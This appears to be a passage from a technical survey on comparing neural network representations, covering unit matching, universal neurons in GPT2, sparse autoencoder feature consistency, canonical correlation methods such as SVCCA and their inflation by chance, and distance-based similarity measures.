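| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In conv1 and conv2, the loss hardly rose until the sparsity penalty λ exceeded 10⁻³. At a setting that balanced accuracy and sparsity, the mapping used an average of 4.7 units to predict each unit in conv1, with a loss of 0.235, and an average of 2.5 units in conv2, with a loss of 0.392. Prediction was poor in the higher layers whatever the penalty, and Li and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

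Li and colleagues conclude from these results that the first two layers use a mix of local and "slightly distributed" codes. A good one-to-one match suggests a local code, in which a single unit represents a feature. A unit that matches poorly but that a few units in the other network predict well suggests a slightly distributed code, in which a small group of units represents the feature. If prediction had required nearly all the units, the code would have been fully distributed.

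The argument against a fully distributed code is sound for conv1. If the second network's layer were a random rotation of the first's, each of its units would be a mixture of nearly all 96 units in the first, and no mapping with five weights would predict it well.

The case for conv2 is much weaker. Under the heaviest penalties, the loss in every layer settles at around 0.5, which is presumably the loss of a mapping that predicts nothing. If so, the sparse mapping for conv1 leaves about 47% of the variance unexplained, and the one for conv2 leaves about 78%. The conv2 mapping then predicts no better than a single partner unit with a correlation of 0.47. It may have few weights because few of them improved the prediction enough to offset the penalty.

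The comparison with the dense mapping is also doubtful. On its training data, a fully trained mapping without a penalty should never do worse than one with a penalty, because it could use the same weights. But in all five layers the loss is higher at λ = 0 than at λ = 10⁻⁴. Overfitting is an unlikely cause with so few weights and so much data, so the dense mappings had probably not finished training. The figures 4.7 and 2.5 are also averages over all the units in a layer. Supporting the inference would require figures for the units without a one-to-one match, which are the ones supposed to have the slightly distributed code.

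Clustering gave some direct support for the idea of small shared groups. Li and colleagues clustered the units of both networks together, based on the correlations between them. One cluster in conv2 contained four units from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. Another contained three units from each network, which responded to red and magenta objects. The networks seem to cover the same small region of activation space with different units, and sometimes with different numbers of units. Canonical correlation takes this idea further by comparing whole layers without pairing units.

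### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the method to text in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used replications of GPT2 trained from five random starting points. GPT2 is a small language model from 2019 that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The larger version, GPT2-medium, has 98,304 units in its feed-forward layers. They correlated every unit of one model with every unit of the other four, in all layers, over 100 million tokens.

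They also added the missing baseline. For each layer, they multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer, so that each new axis is a mixture of all its units. The rotated layer carries nearly the same information, but no longer in individual units. The excess correlation of a unit is then

average over the other models of (highest r with a real unit − highest r with a rotated axis)

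If a unit correlates as well with random mixtures as with real units, its match is not evidence that single units have converged. Gurnee and colleagues call a unit a "universal neuron" if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they say that no threshold is principled. This is stricter than requiring a correlation above 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, for example, a unit needs an average correlation above 0.7.

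Only 1,253 units in GPT2-medium passed, or about 1.3% (the paper gives 1.23%, which does not quite match its own count). The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Units that had a close partner in one model tended to have one in all of them, and partners were usually at a similar depth. In the image networks, 83% of conv1 units had a partner, but the threshold, baseline, type of network and layer depth were all different, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the gap.

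The few universal units were unusually easy to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests, each based on a yes-or-no property of the text, such as whether a token contains a digit. They scored each test by the share of a unit's variance that the property accounts for, which is the ratio B/S from discriminant analysis applied to a single unit. The most common type of unit responded to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found universal units that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and second most strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other units responded to a comma in the previous token, to negation, or to places in Canada.

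They used mutual information instead for units that respond to a token's position in the text, because a correlation with position could miss a unit that is active at the start, inactive in the middle and active again later.

Many universal units seemed to be duplicates. In GPT2-medium, 105 of them responded to the marker at the beginning of the text. Their weights, however, were rarely close to identical. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that such units respond to the same common feature but to different rarer ones. A correlation over 100 million tokens depends mostly on common features, so the difference would hardly affect it.

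Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training, using a much smaller sample of 5 million tokens. The share of universal units rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through training to 5.71% at three quarters. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one stage were still universal at the next. Lowering the excess correlation threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled the share at the last stage, to 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 roughly halved the share, to 2.41%.

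### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

If most units have no counterpart, the unit may be the wrong thing to match. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation pattern of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, together with the coefficient that measures how strongly it is present, is called a feature. Researchers hope that each feature represents one thing, even where individual units represent several.

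In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Unlike in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the network being studied stays the same, so any mismatch comes from the autoencoders.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation pattern, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one by the cosine of the angle between their directions. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M,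 and 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

Chance could not produce such matches, because in 768 dimensions, the width of Pythia-160M, the closest of 32,768 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given direction. The form of matching also made little difference, since taking each feature's nearest neighbour gave almost the same share.

Comparing more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients, were less consistent than an older type that penalises the sum of all coefficients. Earlier studies had reported more than 90% shared features for the older type.

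Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, scaled the experiment up to 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time, where a match required a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found 42%, but their dictionary was twice as large and they also required the encoder directions to agree. Of the TopK features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With the older type of autoencoder, at a similar sparsity, only 0.3% of features reappeared in at most 5% of the others, though the reconstructions were worse.

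As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. This suggests that the stability they measured on the trained model depends on what the model has learned and is not just an artifact of the autoencoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found a pattern similar to the 2015 result. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the directions from one autoencoder spanned much the same subspace as those from another. In an artificial dataset with 20 features placed in a two-dimensional plane, the autoencoders recovered the plane but learned different directions within it each time. They think the same may happen in real models. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable features there have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a random subspace of that size would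 contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction.

Different studies also report different scores. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) lists three: the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour, the fraction of features with a neighbour above 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter criterion. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistency should be a priority and report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. Their score is the mean similarity over matched pairs, so it does not contradict a finding that 42% of features pass a threshold.

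The threshold of 0.7 had little justification until Karl Li (2026; not the Li of the 2015 study) tested what matched features do. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, he removed a feature from an image network, then separately removed its match from another autoencoder, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the 2,560 matched pairs passed. None passed when he shuffled the partners, or when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions.

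In the setting with the fewest passes, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. The reason is that two features can add the same direction to different inputs. At the layer where the features are removed, the error is

1 + s² − 2scρ

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' lists of coefficients over the same inputs, and s is the ratio of the sizes of those lists. The smallest possible value, at s = cρ, is 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 and perfect agreement on the inputs, the error is still 0.51, twice the limit. To reach 0.25, the product cρ has to be at least 0.87.

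The quantity ρ is the correlation between two activation vectors, computed without subtracting their means, so using it returns to the kind of comparison Li and colleagues made in 2015. On a new set of images, a rule based on ρ alone wrongly predicted the outcome for 41, 57 and 45 pairs in the three settings, compared with 65, 56 and 81 for the rule based on encoder and decoder directions. The autoencoders were small and trained on 4,000 images each, and Karl Li added the rule based on ρ after seeing the first results. Even so, activations on real inputs seem to predict whether two features have the same effect at least as well as the directions do.

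### Why a shared feature may be neither understood nor used

A high correlation between two units shows that they respond alike on a set of inputs, but not what they respond to. If a researcher labels a unit a dog detector when it actually responds to grass, finding a matching unit in a second network doesn't make the label more accurate, because both networks learned from the same biased photographs.

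Gurnee and colleagues found that universal units were usually interpretable, but features are often reproducible without being interpretable, or the reverse. One feature that Paulo and Belrose describe responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, yet its partner in the second autoencoder was nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high explanation scores even for features of the GPT-2 with random weights. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that random features do as well as trained ones on automatic explanation and several other standard tests. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a feature is real. Matching a feature across networks also does little to show that anyone has understood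 it.

A high correlation between two units does not show that either network uses its unit, because the calculation leaves out the units' outgoing weights. If two networks each had a unit that measured image brightness, and both units had outgoing weights of zero, the units would match perfectly but have no effect on either network's output. Training makes such a pair unlikely, and Gurnee and colleagues report that universal units typically have large weights, which suggests that the networks do use them.

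Even a unit that matters may do the opposite of what its correlations suggest. Near the end of GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found units whose outgoing weights lower the probability of a group of tokens, such as years. These units are active far more often when the next token is a year, so the correlation alone would suggest that they help the model predict years. Gurnee and colleagues think that these units become active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being overconfident.

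A more direct test is to remove the shared units, as researchers had done with translation models before Gurnee and colleagues' study. When Nandan and colleagues set the universal units of GPT2-small to zero, its predictions changed substantially, with by far the largest effect in the first layer. They also say that removing all the other units changed very little. This is hard to believe, because those make up about 94% of the model's feed-forward units. The comparison may have used a smaller control group than the wording implies.

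## Canonical correlation between whole layers

The clusters that Li and colleagues found suggest that two networks can cover the same small region of activation space with different units. A method that pairs units treats this as a mismatch, but the difference may not affect the rest of the network, because every unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum over the whole layer.

A layer's representation can be written as a matrix X, with a row per input and a column per unit. If W holds the next layer's weights, the next layer receives XW. Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units, but if W is also replaced with A⁻¹W, the next layer still receives XA × A⁻¹W = XW. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, therefore wanted a measure that gives the same value for X and XA. They treat each unit's activation vector as a point in a space with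 one axis per input, and the layer as the subspace that those vectors span. Multiplying X by A changes the vectors but not the subspace.

This is a much larger invariance than that of one-to-one matching, which ignores only the order of the units. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, arrange these invariances in a hierarchy. Reordering the units is a special case of rotating or reflecting the layer, which preserves all distances between inputs. Rotations and reflections are special cases of invertible linear maps, which may also stretch some directions and shrink others. Adding a constant to each unit gives an affine map, the most general case they consider.

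### Deriving canonical correlation

Harold Hotelling published canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in 1936. Applied to two layers, it finds the weighted sums of units, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly with each other, then the next most strongly correlated pair, and so on.

The first step is to centre both representations, X and Y, by subtracting each unit's mean. If w and v are lists of weights for the two layers, the weighted sums are Xw and Yv, and their correlation is

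ρ = wᵀ Σ_XY v / √(wᵀ Σ_XX w × vᵀ Σ_YY v)

Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the two layers, and Σ_XY holds the covariance of every unit in X with every unit in Y.

The denominator makes this awkward to maximise, because units in the same layer correlate with one another. The second step, called whitening, removes those correlations and gives every direction in each layer a variance of 1. Setting a = Σ_XX^½ w and b = Σ_YY^½ v turns the formula into

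ρ = aᵀ M b / (length of a × length of b), where M = Σ_XX^−½ Σ_XY Σ_YY^−½

The third step is to take the singular value decomposition of M, the cross-covariance of the whitened layers. This expresses M as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, where the amounts of stretch are the singular values. The largest singular value is the highest correlation that a weighted sum of one layer's units can reach with a weighted sum of the other's. The second is the highest that remains for sums uncorrelated with the first pair. These singular values are the canonical correlations, and there are as many of them as there are units in the smaller layer.

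For example, let E, C and T be three unrelated signals with a variance of 1, for edges, colour and texture. Layer X has two units that output E + C and E − C, and layer Y has two that output E + T and E − T. Each unit has a variance of 2 and is uncorrelated with the other unit in its layer, so whitening only divides its output by √2. Every entry of M is then 0.5, which is also the correlation of every unit in X with every unit in Y, so unit matching would find no pair better than any other. The singular values of M are 1 and 0, so the layers share one direction exactly (the sum of the two units is 2E in both) and have nothing else in common.

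With one unit on each side, CCA gives the absolute value of Pearson's correlation. If the layers jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, the canonical correlations also determine their mutual information, which is −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²) bits. For other distributions, CCA measures only linear dependence, so it would miss the dependence between a signal that is symmetric around zero and a unit that squares it.

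Whitening also removes differences in how much the activations vary along each direction. If colour were a hundred times weaker in layer X, the canonical correlations would still be 1 and 0. Most later refinements and objections concern this property.

### SVCCA

A layer with hundreds of units usually has many directions along which its activations hardly vary. Raghu and colleagues considered these mostly noise, and whitening inflates them to the same size as the rest. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first applies a singular value decomposition to each layer separately and keeps only the largest directions, enough to account for 99% of the variance. It then applies CCA to what is left and averages the correlations:

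SVCCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) / size of the smaller layer

The paper's appendix computes the 99% from the singular values, although variance is proportional to their squares. With singular values of 10 and 1, the first direction holds 99.01% of the variance but only 91% of the sum of the singular values, so the rule in the appendix would keep both directions, while a rule based on variance would keep only the first.

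Raghu and colleagues justify the first step, which removes noise, with an example. Layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A. The other 150 are noise in B, but useful and different from A in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C. Removing the noise leaves B with 50 directions and C with 200, so the two cases now look different. The average correlation is still 1 for both pairs, because it is calculated by dividing by the size of the smaller layer, which is 50 both times. A researcher therefore has to look at the number of directions kept as well as the average.

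In convolutional layers, what counts as a unit depends on the comparison. To compare the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues count each channel as one unit, as Li and colleagues did. To compare different layers, whose positions do not correspond, they count every position in every channel as a separate unit. A layer of 64 channels with 32 by 32 positions then has 65,536 units and a covariance matrix of 4.3 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues show that a Fourier transform of each channel makes almost all of these entries zero, if the data contain every shifted version of each image and the layers treat opposite edges of the image as joined. The remaining entries form 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, about a thousandth of the original number.

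They tested the directions on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed the directions for a layer from two networks with different random starting weights. They then projected one network's activations onto the first k directions and passed the result through the rest of that network without retraining. With 25 directions, the accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 dimensions of a fully connected layer. They needed far more units to reach that accuracy, whether they kept random units or those with the highest activations. Even 100 well-chosen units could not match the accuracy of the first 20 directions, so each direction is spread over at least five units on average.

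This experiment changes the network's activity and measures its output, so it is evidence that the network uses the directions. It is weaker evidence that agreement between networks makes them important, because both baselines consist of single units, and the 25 directions with the most variance in one network might have done as well. The number 25 is also less surprising than it seems, because the ten output units of such a network receive only ten weighted sums from the last hidden layer. Ten directions would be enough in that layer if the researcher took them from the output weights, as Bullinaria did.

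Raghu and colleagues also computed CCA scores between single output units and the layers of a larger network trained on ImageNet. The score for "firetruck" rose earlier in the network than the scores for four dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had almost identical curves across the layers. With only one variable on one side, CCA amounts to linear regression, so these curves show how well a weighted sum of each layer's units predicts the network's output for a class.

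### Layers that settle from the bottom up

SVCCA takes little enough computation that researchers can compare every layer at many points in training with every layer of the finished network. The layers nearest the input reached their final representations first and later layers followed, except for the very top ones, in both a plain convolutional network and a residual network (which has connections that skip layers). Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found the same order in recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time.

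Some of this is to be expected, since a layer receives its input from the layers below and can hardly settle while they are still changing, unless CCA ignores the changes. The interesting part is that the lower layers settled sooner than the upper ones.

Raghu and colleagues used the pattern in a method called freeze training, which stops updating each layer after a fraction of the training time equal to its position divided by the number of layers. In a network of ten layers, the third would stop after 30% of the training and the tenth would train to the end. If all ten layers required equal computation, the schedule would save about 45% of the work of computing gradients, which are used to update the weights. Over ten runs, accuracy on new images was slightly better than with ordinary training. The lower layers evidently did not need the later updates, which a similarity score alone could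 not have established.

### Projection weighting

Morcos and colleagues objected to the plain average because it weights every canonical correlation equally. They compared layers during training with their final state and found that many correlations were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They then took the 100 directions that were most correlated between an early point and the halfway point of training, and the 100 that were least correlated. The first group stayed stable for the rest of training, while the second soon stopped resembling the layer. They concluded that the unstable directions are noise, which lowers the average.

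Their remedy is to weight each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for. If hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable (the weighted sum of units, evaluated on every input and scaled to length 1) and zⱼ is the activation vector of unit j, then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|

distance = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where ⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In the earlier example, suppose colour is only a tenth as strong in layer X, so that its units output E + 0.1C and E − 0.1C. The canonical correlations are still 1 and 0, and their plain average is 0.5. The weights are now in the ratio 2 to 0.2, so the weighted average is 0.91. Almost everything that happens in layer X also happens in layer Y.

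The reverse is not true, because half the variance in Y comes from texture, so the average with weights from Y is 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains it by showing that the method is close to linear regression. If the formula used squares instead of absolute values in the weights, and squared the correlations, it would give the share of one layer's variance that a linear prediction from the other layer explains.

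In an artificial test with 200 units and 2,000 inputs, the weighted score remained nearly constant as the share of noise dimensions grew, while the plain average fell steeply and SVCCA was in between. However, the noise was much weaker than the signal, and the score's weighting discounts weak noise. Morcos and colleagues argue that noise is also weaker than signal in real networks, since researchers can usually delete small connection weights without much harm.

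### True labels and random labels

A network can learn to classify its training images perfectly even if the labels are random, but it has to memorise them because they are unrelated to the images' content. Morcos and colleagues used this to test whether similarity between networks reflects what they have learned. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with a single shared set of shuffled labels. All ten fitted their training data almost perfectly. The researchers averaged each channel over its positions and calculated the weighted CCA distance between every pair of networks at each layer.

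In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, probably because any network needs to detect simple features such as edges. In the later layers, the networks trained on the true labels were much more alike than the ones that had memorised. Two memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true labels, even though they had learned the same answers. The memorising networks' outputs agreed on the training images but not on new ones.

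Cosine and Euclidean distances between the activations did not show this difference. Unweighted CCA showed the broad pattern but not the increase in similarity over the last two layers of the true-label networks. Even with true labels, the distances in later layers were well above zero, so the networks shared only part of their representations.

Morcos and colleagues also varied the width of the networks, from a quarter of the standard number of channels to seven times as many. Groups of wide networks were much more alike than groups of narrow ones. Across pairs of networks, the CCA distance, calculated on training images, had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on test images. The researchers suggest that this distance could predict test accuracy without held-out data.

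The figure of −0.96 does not support such a general claim. The networks differed in width, and wider networks were both more accurate and more similar to each other, so almost any quantity that grows with width would correlate strongly with accuracy. Another experiment in the same paper, with 200 networks of identical size, gives the claim less support. The networks fell into five clusters, which corresponded to the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), and many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy.

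### Why few inputs inflate the score

CCA chooses weights for both layers to give the highest correlation, and with enough weights it will find a high correlation even between unrelated layers. Bullinaria had the same problem with discriminant analysis, which separated random groups of words perfectly when he had 300 units and 160 words.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for two unrelated layers with p units each and random Gaussian activations on n inputs. Centring removes one dimension, so each activation vector lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each layer spans a random subspace of p dimensions within it. Take any vector of length 1 from the second subspace. Its squared length divides among the n − 1 axes, and since no axis is special, the p axes that belong to the first subspace receive an average share of p/(n − 1). The mean squared canonical correlation is the average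 of this share over p perpendicular vectors, so its expected value is

mean of ρ² = p / (n − 1), as long as p is below n

For p = 100, this gives the second column below. The other columns are approximations from the theory of large random matrices.

| Inputs | Mean squared correlation | Mean correlation | Largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
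| 201 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 101 inputs, each 100-unit layer spans the whole centred space, so any pattern in one layer is a weighted sum of units in the other, and even unrelated layers get a perfect score. SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which makes the inflation worse for moderate samples. With 1,001 inputs, about ten times the number of units, the expected score for unrelated layers is still 0.27.

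For SVCCA, p is the number of directions kept, so discarding small directions reduces the inflation. Projection weighting does not, because it only changes the weights in an average of inflated correlations. Shuffling the rows of one matrix pairs each input in one layer with a random input in the other, and the correlations that remain directly estimate the chance level for that data. Morcos and colleagues describe a statistical test of how many canonical correlations exceed chance, but set it aside because it requires too much computation.

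Chance correlation probably doesn't explain their main results. The widest layers in the random-label experiment had 512 channels, so if the researchers used all 50,000 training images, chance would contribute a mean squared correlation of about 0.01, and it would contribute equally to both groups. Chance could affect the comparison of widths more, because it produces higher correlations in wider layers. To address this, the researchers used a random subset of 128 channels from the final layer of every network. Any bias from sampling a smaller share of a wide network's channels would make wide networks look less alike.

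### The price of ignoring linear maps

Kornblith and colleagues proved that the problem affects every similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps, including CCA. Suppose X and Y are two representations of the same n inputs with p units each, where p is at least n, and both have rank n, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the others. Under any such index, X and Y are equally similar to any other representation Z.

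The proof adds p − n rows to each matrix so that both become square and invertible. Some invertible matrix A then turns the first padded matrix into the second, and therefore X into Y. An index that is unchanged by A cannot distinguish X from Y. For example, if a trained and an untrained network each have 1,000 units in a layer and are tested on 500 images, every such index will rate both networks as equally similar to any third one. Mutual information is unchanged by even more transformations than CCA is, so the theorem covers it too, and Kornblith and colleagues consider it unsuitable for comparing layers. The theorem does not strictly apply to SVCCA when the maps change which directions it keeps, or to projection weighting, because the weights depend on scale.

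More data would solve this problem for many layers, but Kornblith and colleagues also object to the invariance itself. Although the next layer can undo any invertible linear map, stretching a layer's activations changes what the later layers learn, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first from the directions with the most variance. Networks with different starting weights also develop similar high-variance directions. Yet CCA gives two networks that share only their highest-variance directions the same score as two that share only their lowest-variance ones. Kornblith and colleagues prefer a measure that ignores rotations but not stretches, and their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is much better at recognising corresponding layers in different networks.

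CCA is appropriate, given enough inputs, for testing whether a later layer with suitable weights could extract the same information from both representations, because stretching is irrelevant to that question. The size of each direction does matter when comparing how two networks organise their inputs.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now prefer CKA to SVCCA. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which examines networks after an attempt to make them forget some of their training data, notes that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing independently trained networks. It repeats its analysis with SVCCA as a check and finds a similar pattern across layers, although the scores for the last two layers are lower. Researchers still use SVCCA regularly, often on language models, and their studies vary widely in how they account for correlation that arises by chance.

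*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) shows how much the choice of summary statistic matters. It compares groups of coordinates associated with a behaviour in different language models, then does the same with random coordinates. For the random coordinates, the largest canonical correlation was 0.667 in one setting and 0.817 in the other, while the means were 0.222 and 0.233. It concludes that a single high correlation is not decisive. Some of the correlation between random coordinates may reflect information the models share, but the gap between the largest and the mean is what one would expect from the calculation for unrelated layers.

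In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, a language model from the same family that is about four times as large. They trained sparse autoencoders on both models, matched features whose activations were correlated, and applied SVCCA to the weights of the matched features. The score peaked at 0.73 for layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one, and was about 0.35 in early layers. Randomly paired features scored between 0.005 and 0.034, so chance explains very little of the result.

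The baseline was higher for smaller sets of features related to a theme, possibly because each set had fewer features. "Nature and people" scored 0.63 against 0.17 for shuffled features, and "emotion and time" scored 0.62 against 0.13. "Country and people" scored only 0.03, while shuffled features scored 0.13. Son and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the models represent this combination differently, but a real match should not do much worse than a random one, so the score may reflect the method more than the models.

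Papers also use the name SVCCA for different procedures. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the official code with its default settings, which remove only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰. In most layers, this will leave far more directions than the 99% rule, so the correlations can be more inflated. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) uses SVCCA to compare weights instead of activations. The weights come from two probes, small models trained to predict a property from the activations of a model that handles images and text. This comparison uses no inputs, so the chance level depends on the number of directions kept divided by the width of the layer. For ten directions out of 4,096, the mean squared correlation expected by chance would be 0.002.

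Inflation is a greater concern in *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026), in which Huang, Cao and colleagues studied attention heads in models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Pythia families. Attention heads carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers recorded each head's activations on 400 reasoning puzzles, measured the similarity of every pair of heads, and linked the most similar quarter of pairs to form a network. Models whose heads formed tight clusters with short paths between them did better on the puzzles.

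Their similarity score keeps 99% of the variance but replaces the average with the sum of a transformed correlation, ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), over all the directions kept. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum depends on the number of directions. This effect could be severe with 400 inputs. Two unrelated heads that each keep 100 directions would have a mean correlation of about 0.44 and a sum above 40, while two heads that each keep ten directions, all correlated at 0.9, would score only 15. The links could therefore partly reflect how many directions each head uses rather than how similarly the heads respond.

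Huang and colleagues compare their networks of heads with randomly rewired ones, which tests the pattern of links but not the similarity scores that produced them. Shuffling the puzzles for one head in each pair would test the scores, but they do not report doing this. They also used the network of heads to decide how many weights to remove from each part of a model, and the reduced model predicted text better than models reduced using other allocation methods. This is evidence that the scores are useful in practice, but they could be useful without measuring shared representations.

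Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, applied SVCCA to eight pairs of language models, using 64 components for each. Differences between pairs therefore cannot come from the number of components kept, as they could for the attention heads. The correlation expected by chance still depends on the number of inputs. For two unrelated sets of 64 components, the expected mean squared correlation would be 0.006 with 10,000 inputs and 0.32 with 200.

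To test directly whether one model can use another's representation, they also fitted a linear map from the final hidden layer of one language model to that of another, then used the second model's output layer to produce answers. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% with its own output layer and 68% with Llama3-8B's. In the other direction, Llama3-8B fell from 58% to 48%. For writing text, success depended heavily on how similarly the two models split text into tokens.

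The maps worked only for the last one or two layers and failed almost completely in early and middle layers. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models share the layout of their outputs but not their internal reasoning. Son and colleagues, by contrast, found the most similarity in the middle layers. They compared two models from the same family and selected the best-matching features before measuring, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a high SVCCA score between selected features does not guarantee that one model could use the other's layer.

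## Comparing which inputs a network treats as alike

Canonical correlation compares two layers by the directions they share. Researchers can also compare layers by how they arrange the inputs. If both layers place cats near dogs and far from lorries, they are alike in that respect, even if their individual units differ. Sejnowski and Rosenberg saw this kind of agreement in 1987, when the trees for their three NETtalk networks matched although the units did not, but they judged the match by eye.

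### Correlating the distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replaced judgements of how similar two networks are with a number. They ran both networks on the same m inputs and, in each network, calculated the Euclidean distance between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Each network then had a list of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and Pearson's correlation between the two lists measured the networks' similarity. They published a fuller account in 2000.

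Suppose two small networks receive the same four inputs: a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry. Network A has two hidden units. One outputs 0 for the smaller member of each kind (cat and car) and 3 for the larger (dog and lorry). The other outputs 0 for animals and 4 for vehicles. Network B has a single hidden unit, which outputs 0 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 4 for the car and 5 for the lorry.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
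|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 3 | 1 |
| cat, car | 4 | 4 |
| cat, lorry | 5 | 5 |
| dog, car | 5 | 3 |
| dog, lorry | 4 | 4 |
| car, lorry | 3 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.80, and computing it did not require deciding which unit of A corresponds to B's only unit. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a network's activations leaves the distances unchanged, and multiplying all the activations by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Stretching the activations along a single direction changes the correlation. Canonical correlation is unaffected by stretching and would give these two layers a perfect score, because B's unit equals a third of A's size unit plus its vehicle unit.

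The method responded to a philosophical objection. Paul Churchland had proposed that a network's activation space captures meaning, with similar concepts lying close together. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that concepts in two different spaces can be compared by position only if the dimensions of those spaces mean the same thing. Deciding whether they do raises the original problem of comparing meanings again. If the objection holds, no two people or networks with different units could be shown to share a concept.

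Laakso and Cottrell accept that the meaning of a state depends on its relations to other states. They argue that networks can still be compared, because a researcher can compare the distances between states in each network without knowing what any dimension means, or even how many there are.

To test the idea, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in different ways, which they liken to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings used the same light measurements. The "real" encoding gave 12 numbers between 0 and 1, the "binary" encoding wrote each number as eight binary digits, and the "Gaussian" encoding spread each number over five units. The "sequential" encoding left out the measurements and gave only the sample's position in the list, as three digits.

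Five networks with three hidden units were trained on each encoding. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks that shared an encoding and above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings. Correlations with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others that used the same encoding, but only 0.23 with their own inputs for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential encoding. The hidden layers had therefore rearranged the samples in much the same way whatever their size.

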